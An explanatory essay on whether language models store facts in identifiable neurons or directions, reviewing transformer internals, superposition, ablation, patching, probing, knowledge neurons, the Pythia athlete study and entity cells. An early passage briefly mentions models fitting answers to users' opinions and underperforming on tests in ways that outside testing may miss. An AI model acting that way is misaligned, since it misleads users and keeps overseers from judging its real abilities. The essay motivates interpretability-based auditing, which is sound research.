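# How a language model's factual beliefs correspond to its internals

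## What a simple correspondence would be

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a competent model gives "Paris" the highest probability. People readily say that the model knows, or believes, that Paris is the capital of France. This may only be shorthand for how the model behaves. It may also be a claim that a particular item among the model's billions of numbers is the belief about Paris, much as one row of a database is the record of a customer's address. Experiments in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, can test that claim.

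Two practical uses depend on a simple correspondence, meaning a match between one believed fact and one small, identifiable part or pattern of the model, which someone can read and change. First, an auditor could look up a belief without relying on the model's answers, which are imperfect evidence of what it believes. A model may fit its answers to the user's opinions or underperform on a test, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the behaviours that testing from outside may miss. Second, an engineer could correct a false belief, or remove a dangerous one, without changing the rest of the model.

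### The prompt's way through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words: here, say, "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on each of the five positions has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself; every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

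h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

so the vector at the end is the original token vector plus everything that any layer has added on the way. A last table converts the final vector at the position of "is" into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the highest logit gives the likeliest next token.

Without its layers, the model could use only the token "is" to predict the next token, so "France" would have no influence on the answer. Each attention head computes how much weight a position should give to itself and to each earlier position, takes information from the streams at those positions, and adds it to the stream at the current one. Heads at "is" can therefore add information that earlier layers have computed at "France" and "capital".

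The feed-forward layers, or MLP layers, process each position separately. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream, and an MLP layer then combines them into the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge. Each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In the standard design, a neuron multiplies the stream vector by a list of input weights to measure how well the vector matches a pattern. It passes the result through a function that suppresses negative values, then adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output. A neuron whose pattern was "France together with capital", and whose output vector raised the logit of "Paris", would be about the simplest way to store the fact that Paris is the capital of France.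 Researchers have looked for such "knowledge neurons".

### Weights, activations and fact triples

The input patterns and output vectors consist of weights, numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. How strongly a neuron fires and what the residual stream contains are activations, which the model computes anew each time it runs. Saying that a model holds the Paris fact can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the weights enable the network to turn "France" and "capital" into "Paris" whenever a prompt asks for France's capital, which is true even when the model isn't running. It can also mean that "Paris" is present in some vector at some layer during a particular run.

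The weights and activations can represent different things. A prompt that begins "In this story the capital of France is Lyon" can put Lyon into the activations without changing any weights. During a conversation about bread, the weights still store the Paris fact, but the activations may show no trace of it. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the field has concentrated on activations and paid little attention to how the weights produce them, so many experiments bear more directly on the event in the activations than on the disposition in the weights.

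Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. The prompts "France's capital city is" and "La capitale de la France est" correspond to the same triple, so one would hope to find the triple inside the model rather than any particular sentence. Neighbouring triples such as (France, currency, euro) and (Germany, capital, Berlin) share a subject or a relation with it, which makes them natural controls. The Paris triple is also a static world fact, meaning that it rarely changes, and training text states it often. However, researchers chose this notation, and the architecture doesn't require a network to divide up what it has learned in the same way.

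### Superposition

Neuroscience has an older version of the neuron for France and capital imagined above, the "grandmother cell", a single neuron for the concept of one's grandmother. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, recall that the idea began as a joke, and that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow. The more plausible theory is distributed representation, in which a concept corresponds to a combination of activations across many neurons. Artificial neurons are also often "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection.

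The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is about France") than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with three colours on two neurons, and the same numbers work for countries. France could be the pair of activations (1, 0), Japan (−0.5, 0.87) and Brazil (−0.5, −0.87), which form three arrows at equal angles. We measure how active a country is by multiplying the current activations by that country's pair, entry by entry, adding the results, and counting a negative total as zero. When only France is active, the activations are (1, 0). The total is then 1 for France and −0.5 for each of the other two, which counts as zero, so two neurons are enough to keep the three countries distinct.

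Sharing neurons causes ambiguity when too many countries are active at once. All three countries at full strength cancel out to (0, 0). France alone at strength 1/3 gives (1/3, 0), but so does France at 1 with Japan and Brazil at 2/3 each, so nobody could tell from the neurons which combination was active. The ambiguity disappears if at most two countries are ever active together, so sharing works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

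If we set the first neuron to zero, the reading for France drops from 1 to 0. An experimenter who tested only France would conclude that this is a France neuron, but the readings for Japan alone and Brazil alone also drop, from 1 to 0.75.

Networks can learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

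Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for full-sized language models. Neurons can also become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. If superposition does occur in these models, it makes their weights harder to interpret too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when features share neurons, the connections between features overlap, and some of the traceable connections are noise. When they trained two toy networks from different random starts, the useful connections were clearly positive in both, while the noisy connections in one were unrelated to those in the other. A connection from France to Paris found in the weights could in principle be useful or noise.

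A search for the Paris fact should therefore consider both single neurons and directions, which are patterns across many neurons or the residual stream.

### Five demands

Five separate demands make up a simple correspondence. For the Paris fact they are:

1. The fact is localised: a small part of the model is necessary for it, sufficient for it and specific to it.
2. The fact is stable: the same part serves it across wordings, languages, tasks and contexts, and after further training.
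3. The fact is readable by a simple rule: an inspector can tell from the part which city the model has down as the capital, without an elaborate decoder.
4. The fact is changeable on its own: altering the part makes the model answer "Lyon" and leaves Berlin, the euro and everything else in place.
5. The fact is held once: no other part can supply the same answer.

It is tempting to treat success on one of these as success on all. Some invented models show why that would be a mistake.

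A model might have one neuron that only supplies "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and use a different neuron after "The French government sits in". The fact would be perfectly localised for each wording, but not stable across wordings. Another model might represent the fact stably, using one fixed pattern for every wording in every language, but spread that pattern so thinly across all the neurons in all the layers that the fact has no meaningful location.

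Being able to read a fact in a model's internals also doesn't guarantee being able to change it, or vice versa. Suppose the residual stream at "France" always contains a direction from which one can read "Paris", but no later layer uses that direction. An auditor could read the fact correctly, but if an engineer overwrote the direction with "Lyon", the model would still answer "Paris". In another model, an engineer might use an automatic search to find a small weight change that makes the model answer "Lyon" and affects nothing else, even though an auditor could not tell from the original weights which city the model would name.

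Finally, a model could hold two complete copies of the fact, in layers 10 and 20. Each copy is easy to read, and the pair is localised, since removing both destroys the answer and nothing else. But the fact is held twice rather than once, so if someone deletes only the copy in layer 10, the model still answers "Paris". Real networks may have this kind of redundancy, and dropout, a training method that switches off activations at random, is one suspected cause. Even a model that met all five demands could leave open whether the item is a belief, which depends on more than where an association is stored.

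### Ablation, patching and probes

Ablation is the crudest way to test whether a fact is stored in a particular component. The experimenter overwrites the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and checks what the model can no longer do. If the model no longer answers "Paris", the component was necessary for that answer under those conditions. But it may have been necessary for reasons other than storing the fact. An activation at "France" may carry the information that the text is English, that it concerns a place, and that the place is France, and ablation removes all of it together.

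Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. In the running example, we run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save its activations. We then run it on "The capital of France is", but replace the activations at one chosen component with the saved Italian ones. Finally, we measure how far the answer has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome", preferably by the difference between their two logits. If the logit for "Paris" is 8 higher than the logit for "Rome" before the patch and 2 higher after it, the patch had an effect of 6. Repeating this over layers and positions shows which components carry the difference between the prompts. It doesn't show which components carry what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

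Putting Italian activations into the French run tests whether a component is necessary for the answer "Paris", while putting French activations into the Italian run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that these tests can disagree. If the answer requires both parts A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either part is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. If ablating a component has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the component lacks the fact, because a second copy elsewhere would produce the same result.

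Sufficiency tests can also mislead, because a component can pass one without storing the fact. Copying the whole French residual stream at "is" after the last layer into the Italian run is certain to produce "Paris", because the model's layers have already computed the answer by then. A component like this is an access point, meaning that manipulating it changes recall of the fact, but it need not contain the fact. Barez and colleagues use a stricter test of sufficiency for a circuit, a set of connected components. They replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the other prompt and check whether the circuit alone still gives the answer. They say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

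Neither test measures specificity. A component is specific to the Paris fact if removing it leaves other facts and abilities intact. The only way to find out is to remove it and test the model on controls, such as facts about Berlin and the euro, and ordinary grammar. The two-neuron example above would have failed this test.

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to predict some property from a model's activations. It does not change the model. Alain and Bengio introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, so it is a fair stand-in for the "simple rule" in the demand for readability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one application in which linear probes separated true statements from false ones in a model's early to middle layers. In later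 layers, the information either disappeared or was no longer linear, so a fact may be readable at one depth and not at another.

A probe can be highly accurate for several reasons. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present at all, whether a linear rule can extract it, and how complex a decoder is needed, and warns that a powerful probe may itself learn the task. This is a particular risk with the Paris fact, because a probe trained on activations at "France" with the label "Paris" only needs to recognise France, and the link to Paris can be learned by the probe. A fairer test is to train a rule for reading capitals on other countries and then try it on France. Comparing the probe with one trained on random labels also helps to show how much of its accuracy comes from the probe itself.

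Even a sound probe measures only whether information is available, not whether the model uses it, a point that *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls well established. To test for use, the experimenter has to return to intervening on the model. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, takes the direction that the probe found, subtracts the part of the activation vector that lies along it, and lets the model continue. If the model no longer answers "Paris", and the subtraction removed nothing else of importance, the model was using that information. If it still answers "Paris", it may not have been using that direction, or another route may have supplied the answer.

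## Whether single neurons hold facts

The neuron for France and capital imagined earlier would work like an entry in a lookup table. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the MLP layers of trained language models consist of entries of this general kind. MLP layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so they are a natural place to look for many stored facts.

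### MLP layers as key-value memories

Leaving out biases, which are constants added to each neuron's input, Geva and colleagues write an MLP layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V,

where x is the residual stream vector at one position. Each row of K holds one neuron's input weights, which they call a key, and the matching row of V is its output vector, which they call a value. The function f turns negative matches into zeros, and its result for a neuron is the coefficient that scales that neuron's value.

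Suppose the stream had only three dimensions, for France, Germany and capitals, so that the prompt "The capital of France is" gives x = (1, 0, 1). A Paris neuron has the key (1, 0, 1), a Berlin neuron has the key (0, 1, 1), and each has a value that adds 4 to its city's logit per unit of coefficient. The Paris neuron's coefficient is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the Berlin neuron's is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so the layer adds 8 to "Paris" and 4 to "Berlin". Berlin gains because both keys respond to capitals. Biases can prevent this. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes them in the formula. With a bias of −1 on each neuron, the coefficients become 1 and 0, so the layer adds 4 to "Paris" and nothing to "Berlin". A prompt about France's currency, with x = (1, 0, 0), activates neither neuron with these biases.

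Any MLP layer fits this formula, whatever it has learned, so the formula is not evidence that the layer stores facts. Geva and colleagues looked for evidence in the keys and values of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked 160 neurons at random, found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, though a pattern only had to occur in three of the 25 examples. Most patterns in the lower layers were superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". Neurons in the upper layers more often responded to a topic, such as television shows.

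The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the neuron's strongest trigger in the training text. The words almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Some neurons therefore connect a pattern with its likely continuation, but on this measure most don't.

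Neurons also act in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring word was not the top word of any single neuron. This can easily happen because the neurons' contributions are added together. If one neuron adds 4 to "Lyon" and 3 to "Paris", and another adds 4 to "Rome" and 3 to "Paris", then "Paris" wins with 6 although it is neither neuron's top word. When a single neuron's top word did match its layer's, it was often a very common word, such as "the" or "of". Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may hold very frequent patterns, while other patterns need many neurons together.

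More recent work has shown how much an MLP can store when designed to hold facts. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) describes hand-built MLPs that map keys to values and that transformers can learn to use for recall. For some sets of input vectors, these MLPs store F facts in about F log F bits, the theoretical minimum. Choosing among 1,000 possible answers takes about 10 bits, so 1,000 such facts need about 10,000 bits. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this construction with a simpler one that calculates the weights directly, without training. It treats the MLP as a Hebbian memory, which stores a pair of items by strengthening the connections between the units that represent them. These results show that an MLP can store facts compactly, but not whether ordinary training produces one in which a single neuron holds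 a particular fact.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for such neurons in BERT, an older model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. Their test set contained 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, with between eight and nine phrasings per relation on average. For each prompt, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave every neuron at the position of the blank a score:

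Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα.

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and P(v) is the probability of the right answer when the experimenter fixes the neuron's activation at v. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation goes from zero to its normal value. The derivative measures how fast the probability changes at each point on the way, and the integral adds up those changes. This method applies a general technique called integrated gradients.

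The derivative at a neuron's normal activation can miss influence that shows up along the whole path. Suppose the normal activation is 2, and the probability of "Dublin" is 0.3 when the neuron is off, rises steadily to 0.6 as the activation reaches 1, and then stays level. The derivative at the normal activation is zero, which alone would suggest that the neuron has no influence. Along the path, the derivative is 0.3 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages 0.15. Multiplying by the normal activation of 2 gives a score of 0.3. In practice, Dai and colleagues replaced the integral with a sum over 20 steps.

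The score of 0.3 is also the difference between 0.6 and 0.3, because the integral always equals P(w̄) − P(0) when one neuron changes and the others stay fixed. As defined, then, the score is how much the probability would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero.

A neuron can score highly for reasons unrelated to the fact, for example because it promotes nouns after "is". Dai and colleagues therefore compared paraphrases of each fact. For each phrasing, they selected the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons shared by most phrasings, starting with a threshold of 70% of phrasings and adjusting it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The result was an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because of this procedure, and it doesn't mean that the other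 36,860 or so neurons are irrelevant to the fact.

On average, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. For example, the facts that Dublin is the capital of Ireland and that Berlin is the capital of Germany would typically share about one neuron, and that neuron may have more to do with capitals in general than with either city.

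Dai and colleagues then set the knowledge neurons to zero, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average. Doubling their activation raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a 29% fall takes a probability from 0.60 to about 0.43. For comparison, suppressing neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered the probability by 1.47%. The knowledge neurons also responded to web text outside the test set. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, activation was high on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and low on one that recommended Dublin to visitors.

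In one experiment, researchers tried to replace individual facts by editing the output vectors of about four neurons per fact. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer (its vector in the model's lookup table) and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The model stopped giving its old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the intended new one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

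They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. They measured the effect in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Erasing the place-of-birth relation raised perplexity for birthplaces from 1,450 to 2,996, and for other relations by only 1.1%. But a perplexity of 1,450 suggests that BERT hardly knew people's birthplaces to begin with. Of the four relations they tested, BERT was surest about citizenship, where perplexity rose only from 28 to 38.3.

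### Hubinger and Christiano on the evidence

These figures come from the final version by Dai and colleagues (2022). The first version, from April 2021, reported somewhat larger effects. According to Synced (2021), a technology news site, suppressing the neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 37.03% and amplifying them raised it by 46.42%. A month later, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger recommended the paper in a LessWrong post also called *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). He thought it was probably the most exciting machine learning paper he had read that year and saw possible uses for it in safety. He was most impressed that simply adding and subtracting embeddings could change what the model had learned. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, replied with a list of doubts, and Hubinger then added a note to his post calling the sceptical view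 quite reasonable.

Christiano accepted that interfering with about six neurons out of 40,000 could disrupt recall of a fact, but he doubted that this showed where the fact was stored. Suppressing the neurons reduced the probability of the right answer by only about 40%, so the model evidently retained much of the information. Even a complete loss of recall would not have shown that those neurons stored the fact, because networks can be fragile. Hubinger agreed, but said that finding the first 40% of where a fact is stored would be progress. He did not insist that Dai and colleagues had done this.

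Even "the first 40%" may overstate how much of a fact has been found, because probability is a poor measure of that. Lowering an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.36 takes a drop of about 1 in its logit. Raising it to 0.60 from one in 29,000, the chance of a blind guess from BERT's vocabulary, takes an increase of nearly 11. Measured in logits, the neurons account for less than a tenth of what the model contributes.

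Christiano also found the evidence for specificity weak. Removing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4%. The paper treated this as almost no change, but it was more than he would expect from a model trained with dropout. He concluded that the neurons mattered more for their own fact than for others, which does not establish what else they do. Hubinger agreed that the drop looked rather large.

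He also saw no reason for a network to use individual neurons for individual lookups, which he considered extremely inefficient. The sizes support his view, since a BERT neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, while picking one city out of a thousand takes 10 bits. Hubinger had also been surprised, but thought the effect was more likely to be real if the method worked even on single neurons.

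Christiano also criticised the choice of neurons. He suspected that any sensible method would have found similar ones, including a direct search for neurons whose removal does damage. The attribution formula is close to such a search, since its score equals the loss from switching one neuron off. The suppression experiment therefore largely confirms that the neurons have the effect Dai and colleagues selected them for. The neurons' behaviour on new text from the web is better evidence, but it didn't surprise Christiano either, since neurons selected for responding to Azerbaijan, Baku and "capital" together will naturally respond less when "capital" is missing.

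Christiano thought the evidence from replacing facts was weaker still. Adding the new answer's embedding and subtracting the old answer's should favour the new answer almost anywhere in the network this is done, so success with knowledge neurons doesn't show that they stored the old answer. The first version of the paper gave three examples of replacement and no measurements. All three changed a wrong answer into a right one, and the model had probably already given the right answer substantial probability. Hubinger conceded that he had perhaps been too trusting and that the paper's evidence left open everything Christiano described, and added that all of it could be tested.

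The final version supplied part of what was missing. The success rate of 34.4% comes from a test on ten random facts per relation. In the experiment on erasing relations, Dai and colleagues now set output vectors to zero. In the first version they had inserted the embedding of the "unknown word" token, which both men found odd. But random neurons are too easy a comparison for the replacement test. Many are nearly inactive on any given prompt, so changing their output vectors has almost no effect. A fairer comparison would be other neurons that are strongly active on the same prompt, because if Christiano's argument is right, the edit should often work on those too.

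### Grammar neurons

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the method for finding knowledge neurons on grammar rather than facts about the world. They used pairs such as "cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "cures that horses". In BERT, the search found a plural neuron that was a knowledge neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". A singular neuron appeared for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". Suppressing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which were not part of the search.

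So grammatical number passes the tests that were supposed to identify stored facts, and its neurons lie in the same upper layers. But the plural neuron's effects don't match the grammatical rule. Suppressing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together.

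The manipulations also rarely changed what the model said. Suppressing the grammar neurons made the right word less likely, but it usually remained more likely than the wrong one, so at most 5.2% of the model's choices changed. Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. They conclude that the neurons have concentrated influence but that the rest of the model determines the final output.

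They found a related weakness in ROME, an editing method that rewrites weights in one MLP layer and nearly always succeeds on the prompt it targets. After they changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After they edited the model to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge.

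The grammar experiment seriously weakens the inference that neurons contain a fact if they influence the model's answer. The search finds a few influential neurons for "these" as readily as for "Dublin", so it identifies neurons that help to choose between words, but it does not show that those neurons contain a fact. Niu and colleagues go further and suggest that facts and grammar may depend on the same mechanism. Their evidence for this is weaker, because a model can compute two kinds of information quite differently even when both occupy the same layers and are equally concentrated.

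### Athletes and their sports

Dai and colleagues looked for influential neurons but did not work out how those neurons produce an answer. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work this out for one narrow task, in which the model Pythia-2.8B identifies whether a named athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They used about 1,500 athletes. They first removed everything the task didn't need, which left five MLP layers and a final linear rule that read off the sport. The layers received the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. This reduced model was right 86% of the time.

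A sum of two names is an awkward starting point. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that gives no reason to think that a Michael Duncan or a Tim Jordan would. Any purely linear calculation f has to obey

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan),

so it cannot favour basketball for the two real players without also favouring it for at least one of the invented ones. The layers need a step that responds to a first name and surname only in combination. A single neuron could do this in the same way as the Paris neuron with its bias of −1. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each contribute 1, the total reaches 1 for the full name and 0 for either half.

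The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each recognise some full names in this way and directly add everything the model knows about those people. Two experiments contradicted it. If the neurons worked independently, blocking communication between the five layers should have done little harm, but performance dropped significantly. Nanda and colleagues also disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. A neuron that recognised Jordan and supplied all the facts should have mattered for all nine, but different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the years in which he entered the professional draft and played at the Olympics, possibly because both answers are years.

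A further test checked whether the neurons that directly influence the answer combine the parts of the name themselves. In the median case, only about 23% of a neuron's extra response to the full name arose in that neuron. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier neurons had done some of the combining.

Google DeepMind's team then considered whether early layers scramble each name into a vector unlike that of any other name, and later layers look up the sport from that vector. The pure form of this hypothesis also proved false, because the accuracy of a probe for sport rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A name scrambled without regard to its meaning contains no information about sport, so the probe should have done no better than chance until the lookup began. The team thought that a looser version might be partly true, but admitted that it was very hard to refute.

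One neuron in layer 5 did stand out. For a randomly chosen baseball player and a randomly chosen athlete from another sport, it is more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowered the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559, or a probability of about 57%. That increase in loss was more than three times as large, so such results depend heavily on the value used to replace a neuron's activation.

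This baseball neuron still doesn't store any one fact. It responds to hundreds of players, so it helps with many triples that share an object. Part of what it does is strengthen a baseball signal that earlier layers have already produced. On Wikipedia text, it also responded to "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping", so it isn't specific to baseball. Nanda and colleagues considered their attempt at a full explanation mostly a failure. Their best guess was that several MLP layers look up an athlete together, and that the lookup can't be attributed to particular neurons or even to one layer.

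The Pythia researchers studied only one model and one kind of fact, and they recognised that later components might compensate for a missing neuron and so hide its role. Even so, their results are stronger evidence against single-neuron storage than the criticisms of the BERT experiments. Those criticisms mainly show that Dai and colleagues' data didn't establish the claim, whereas the Pythia researchers tested specific predictions of it and found them wrong.

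### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (April 2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues returned to the idea in a different form. They looked for neurons that represent a particular person, place or work, whatever the text then says about it, and called them "entity cells", after the grandmother cell. Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of one fact, but Yona and colleagues kept the entity fixed and varied the attribute, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name.

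Some neurons are always more active than others, so Yona and colleagues first expressed each activation as a number z, the distance from the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts, measured in standard deviations. They then ranked the neurons by a stability score,

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with z-values of 9 and 11 on two prompts has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 100. One with values of 2 and 18 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 8, and scores only 12.5. The score can also favour weak but steady neurons, since values of 2.9 and 3.1 give 90. Near agreement of that sort can happen by chance when there are few prompts, and the paper lists the use of only two prompts per entity as a limitation.

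Yona and colleagues applied this procedure to 200 popular entities in seven models and got the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For 99% of the entities, the top-ranked neuron lay in layers 0 to 5. Dai and colleagues found BERT's knowledge neurons mostly in its top layers, but they looked at the blank where the answer belongs, whereas Yona and colleagues looked at the entity's name.

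#### Suppressing and activating a cell

To test whether a neuron is necessary for recalling facts about an entity, the researchers multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered gradually from 1 to −3. On their recall scale, 1 is the model's normal performance and 0 is its performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the real one. With the Obama neuron's factor at −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. In this kind of test, 131 of the 200 neurons substantially affected recall about their own entity without destabilising the model.

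Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 does much more than remove the neuron. If the Obama cell normally adds 5 units of its output vector to the stream, setting it to zero takes away those 5, while multiplying by −3 makes it add −15, a change of 20. This strong signal in the opposite direction could cancel information about Obama that other neurons had supplied, so the model might fail this test even if it could recall everything about Obama with the cell switched off. The result for Trump shows that the damage was not general. But the 131 cells out of 200 are those that can disrupt recall, and fewer may be necessary for it.

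The test of sufficiency is more impressive. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the vector at "X" to the average over many entities, which indicated that an entity was present but not which one, and then activated one entity's cells. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely. On questions the model could answer with the real name, activating the right entity's cells recovered 63.3% of the answers, compared with 1.8% for either the average vector alone or another entity's cells.

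Several choices raised the 63.3% figure. It covers only the 109 of 262 questions (41.6%) that the model answered correctly when given the entity's real name, and all 262 were about entities whose neurons had passed the suppression test. For each entity, the experimenters also tried nine strengths, the largest of them 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this can make the results optimistic. In the filtered set, one neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and adding the next few in the ranking raised that only to 42. For nearly half of these well-known entities, the method found no small group of neurons that could restore recall.

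Even after these deductions, the gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is hard to dismiss. Activating one neuron in an early layer often makes the model behave as if a particular name were in the prompt, which is a stronger result than any in the BERT experiments.

#### Spelling, language and further training

The neurons were also fairly stable across different ways of writing a name. When Yona and colleagues repeated the search with misspelt and rephrased versions of "Barack Obama", most versions led to the same neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several languages and scripts. These neurons evidently aren't tied to one sequence of tokens. However, the study tested only one example of each kind of variation, and the search covered names, not whole facts.

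Training Qwen2.5-7B further to follow instructions changed little. The top cell stayed the same for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test.

Some different entities also shared a neuron. Madrid shared one with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. These neurons may respond to a word in the name or to a cluster of related things. The model would need other information to determine which of the two entities a sentence is about.

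#### Other models

The causal effects were much weaker outside the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3-8B, from the same developer, also had early cells, but their effects were less clear. For the other model families, Yona and colleagues used an injection test that allowed up to five cells. To pass, the cells had to restore at least 30% of the probability that the model assigns to the answer when given the real name, and to beat both controls by a set margin.

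| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Entities among these that passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo-7B did well on injection, but suppressing a neuron in that model also harmed recall of the control entity. In these four models, a different spelling or language led to the same top neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why Qwen2.5 stands out.

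Such differences could also explain why the experiments on Pythia found no sign of an entity cell for Michael Jordan. Disabling such a cell in the layers that Nanda and colleagues examined should have harmed all nine facts about him together, and they saw no such pattern. But the 2026 study did not include Pythia among its seven models. The Pythia experiment also left out layers 0 and 1, where many of Qwen2.5's cells lie, and it disabled neurons without reversing their sign.

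#### Identifying Paris and knowing its country

An entity cell responds to mentions of an entity and does not store a fact about it, even if the cell passes every test in every model. The Paris cell becomes active when the text mentions Paris, whether the topic is its government, its population or its restaurants, because the search selects for neurons that respond alike to every attribute. An auditor who found the cell active would learn that the model had recognised Paris, but not whether it treated Paris as the capital of France or of Italy. That information must come from how the rest of the network responds to the cell's output.

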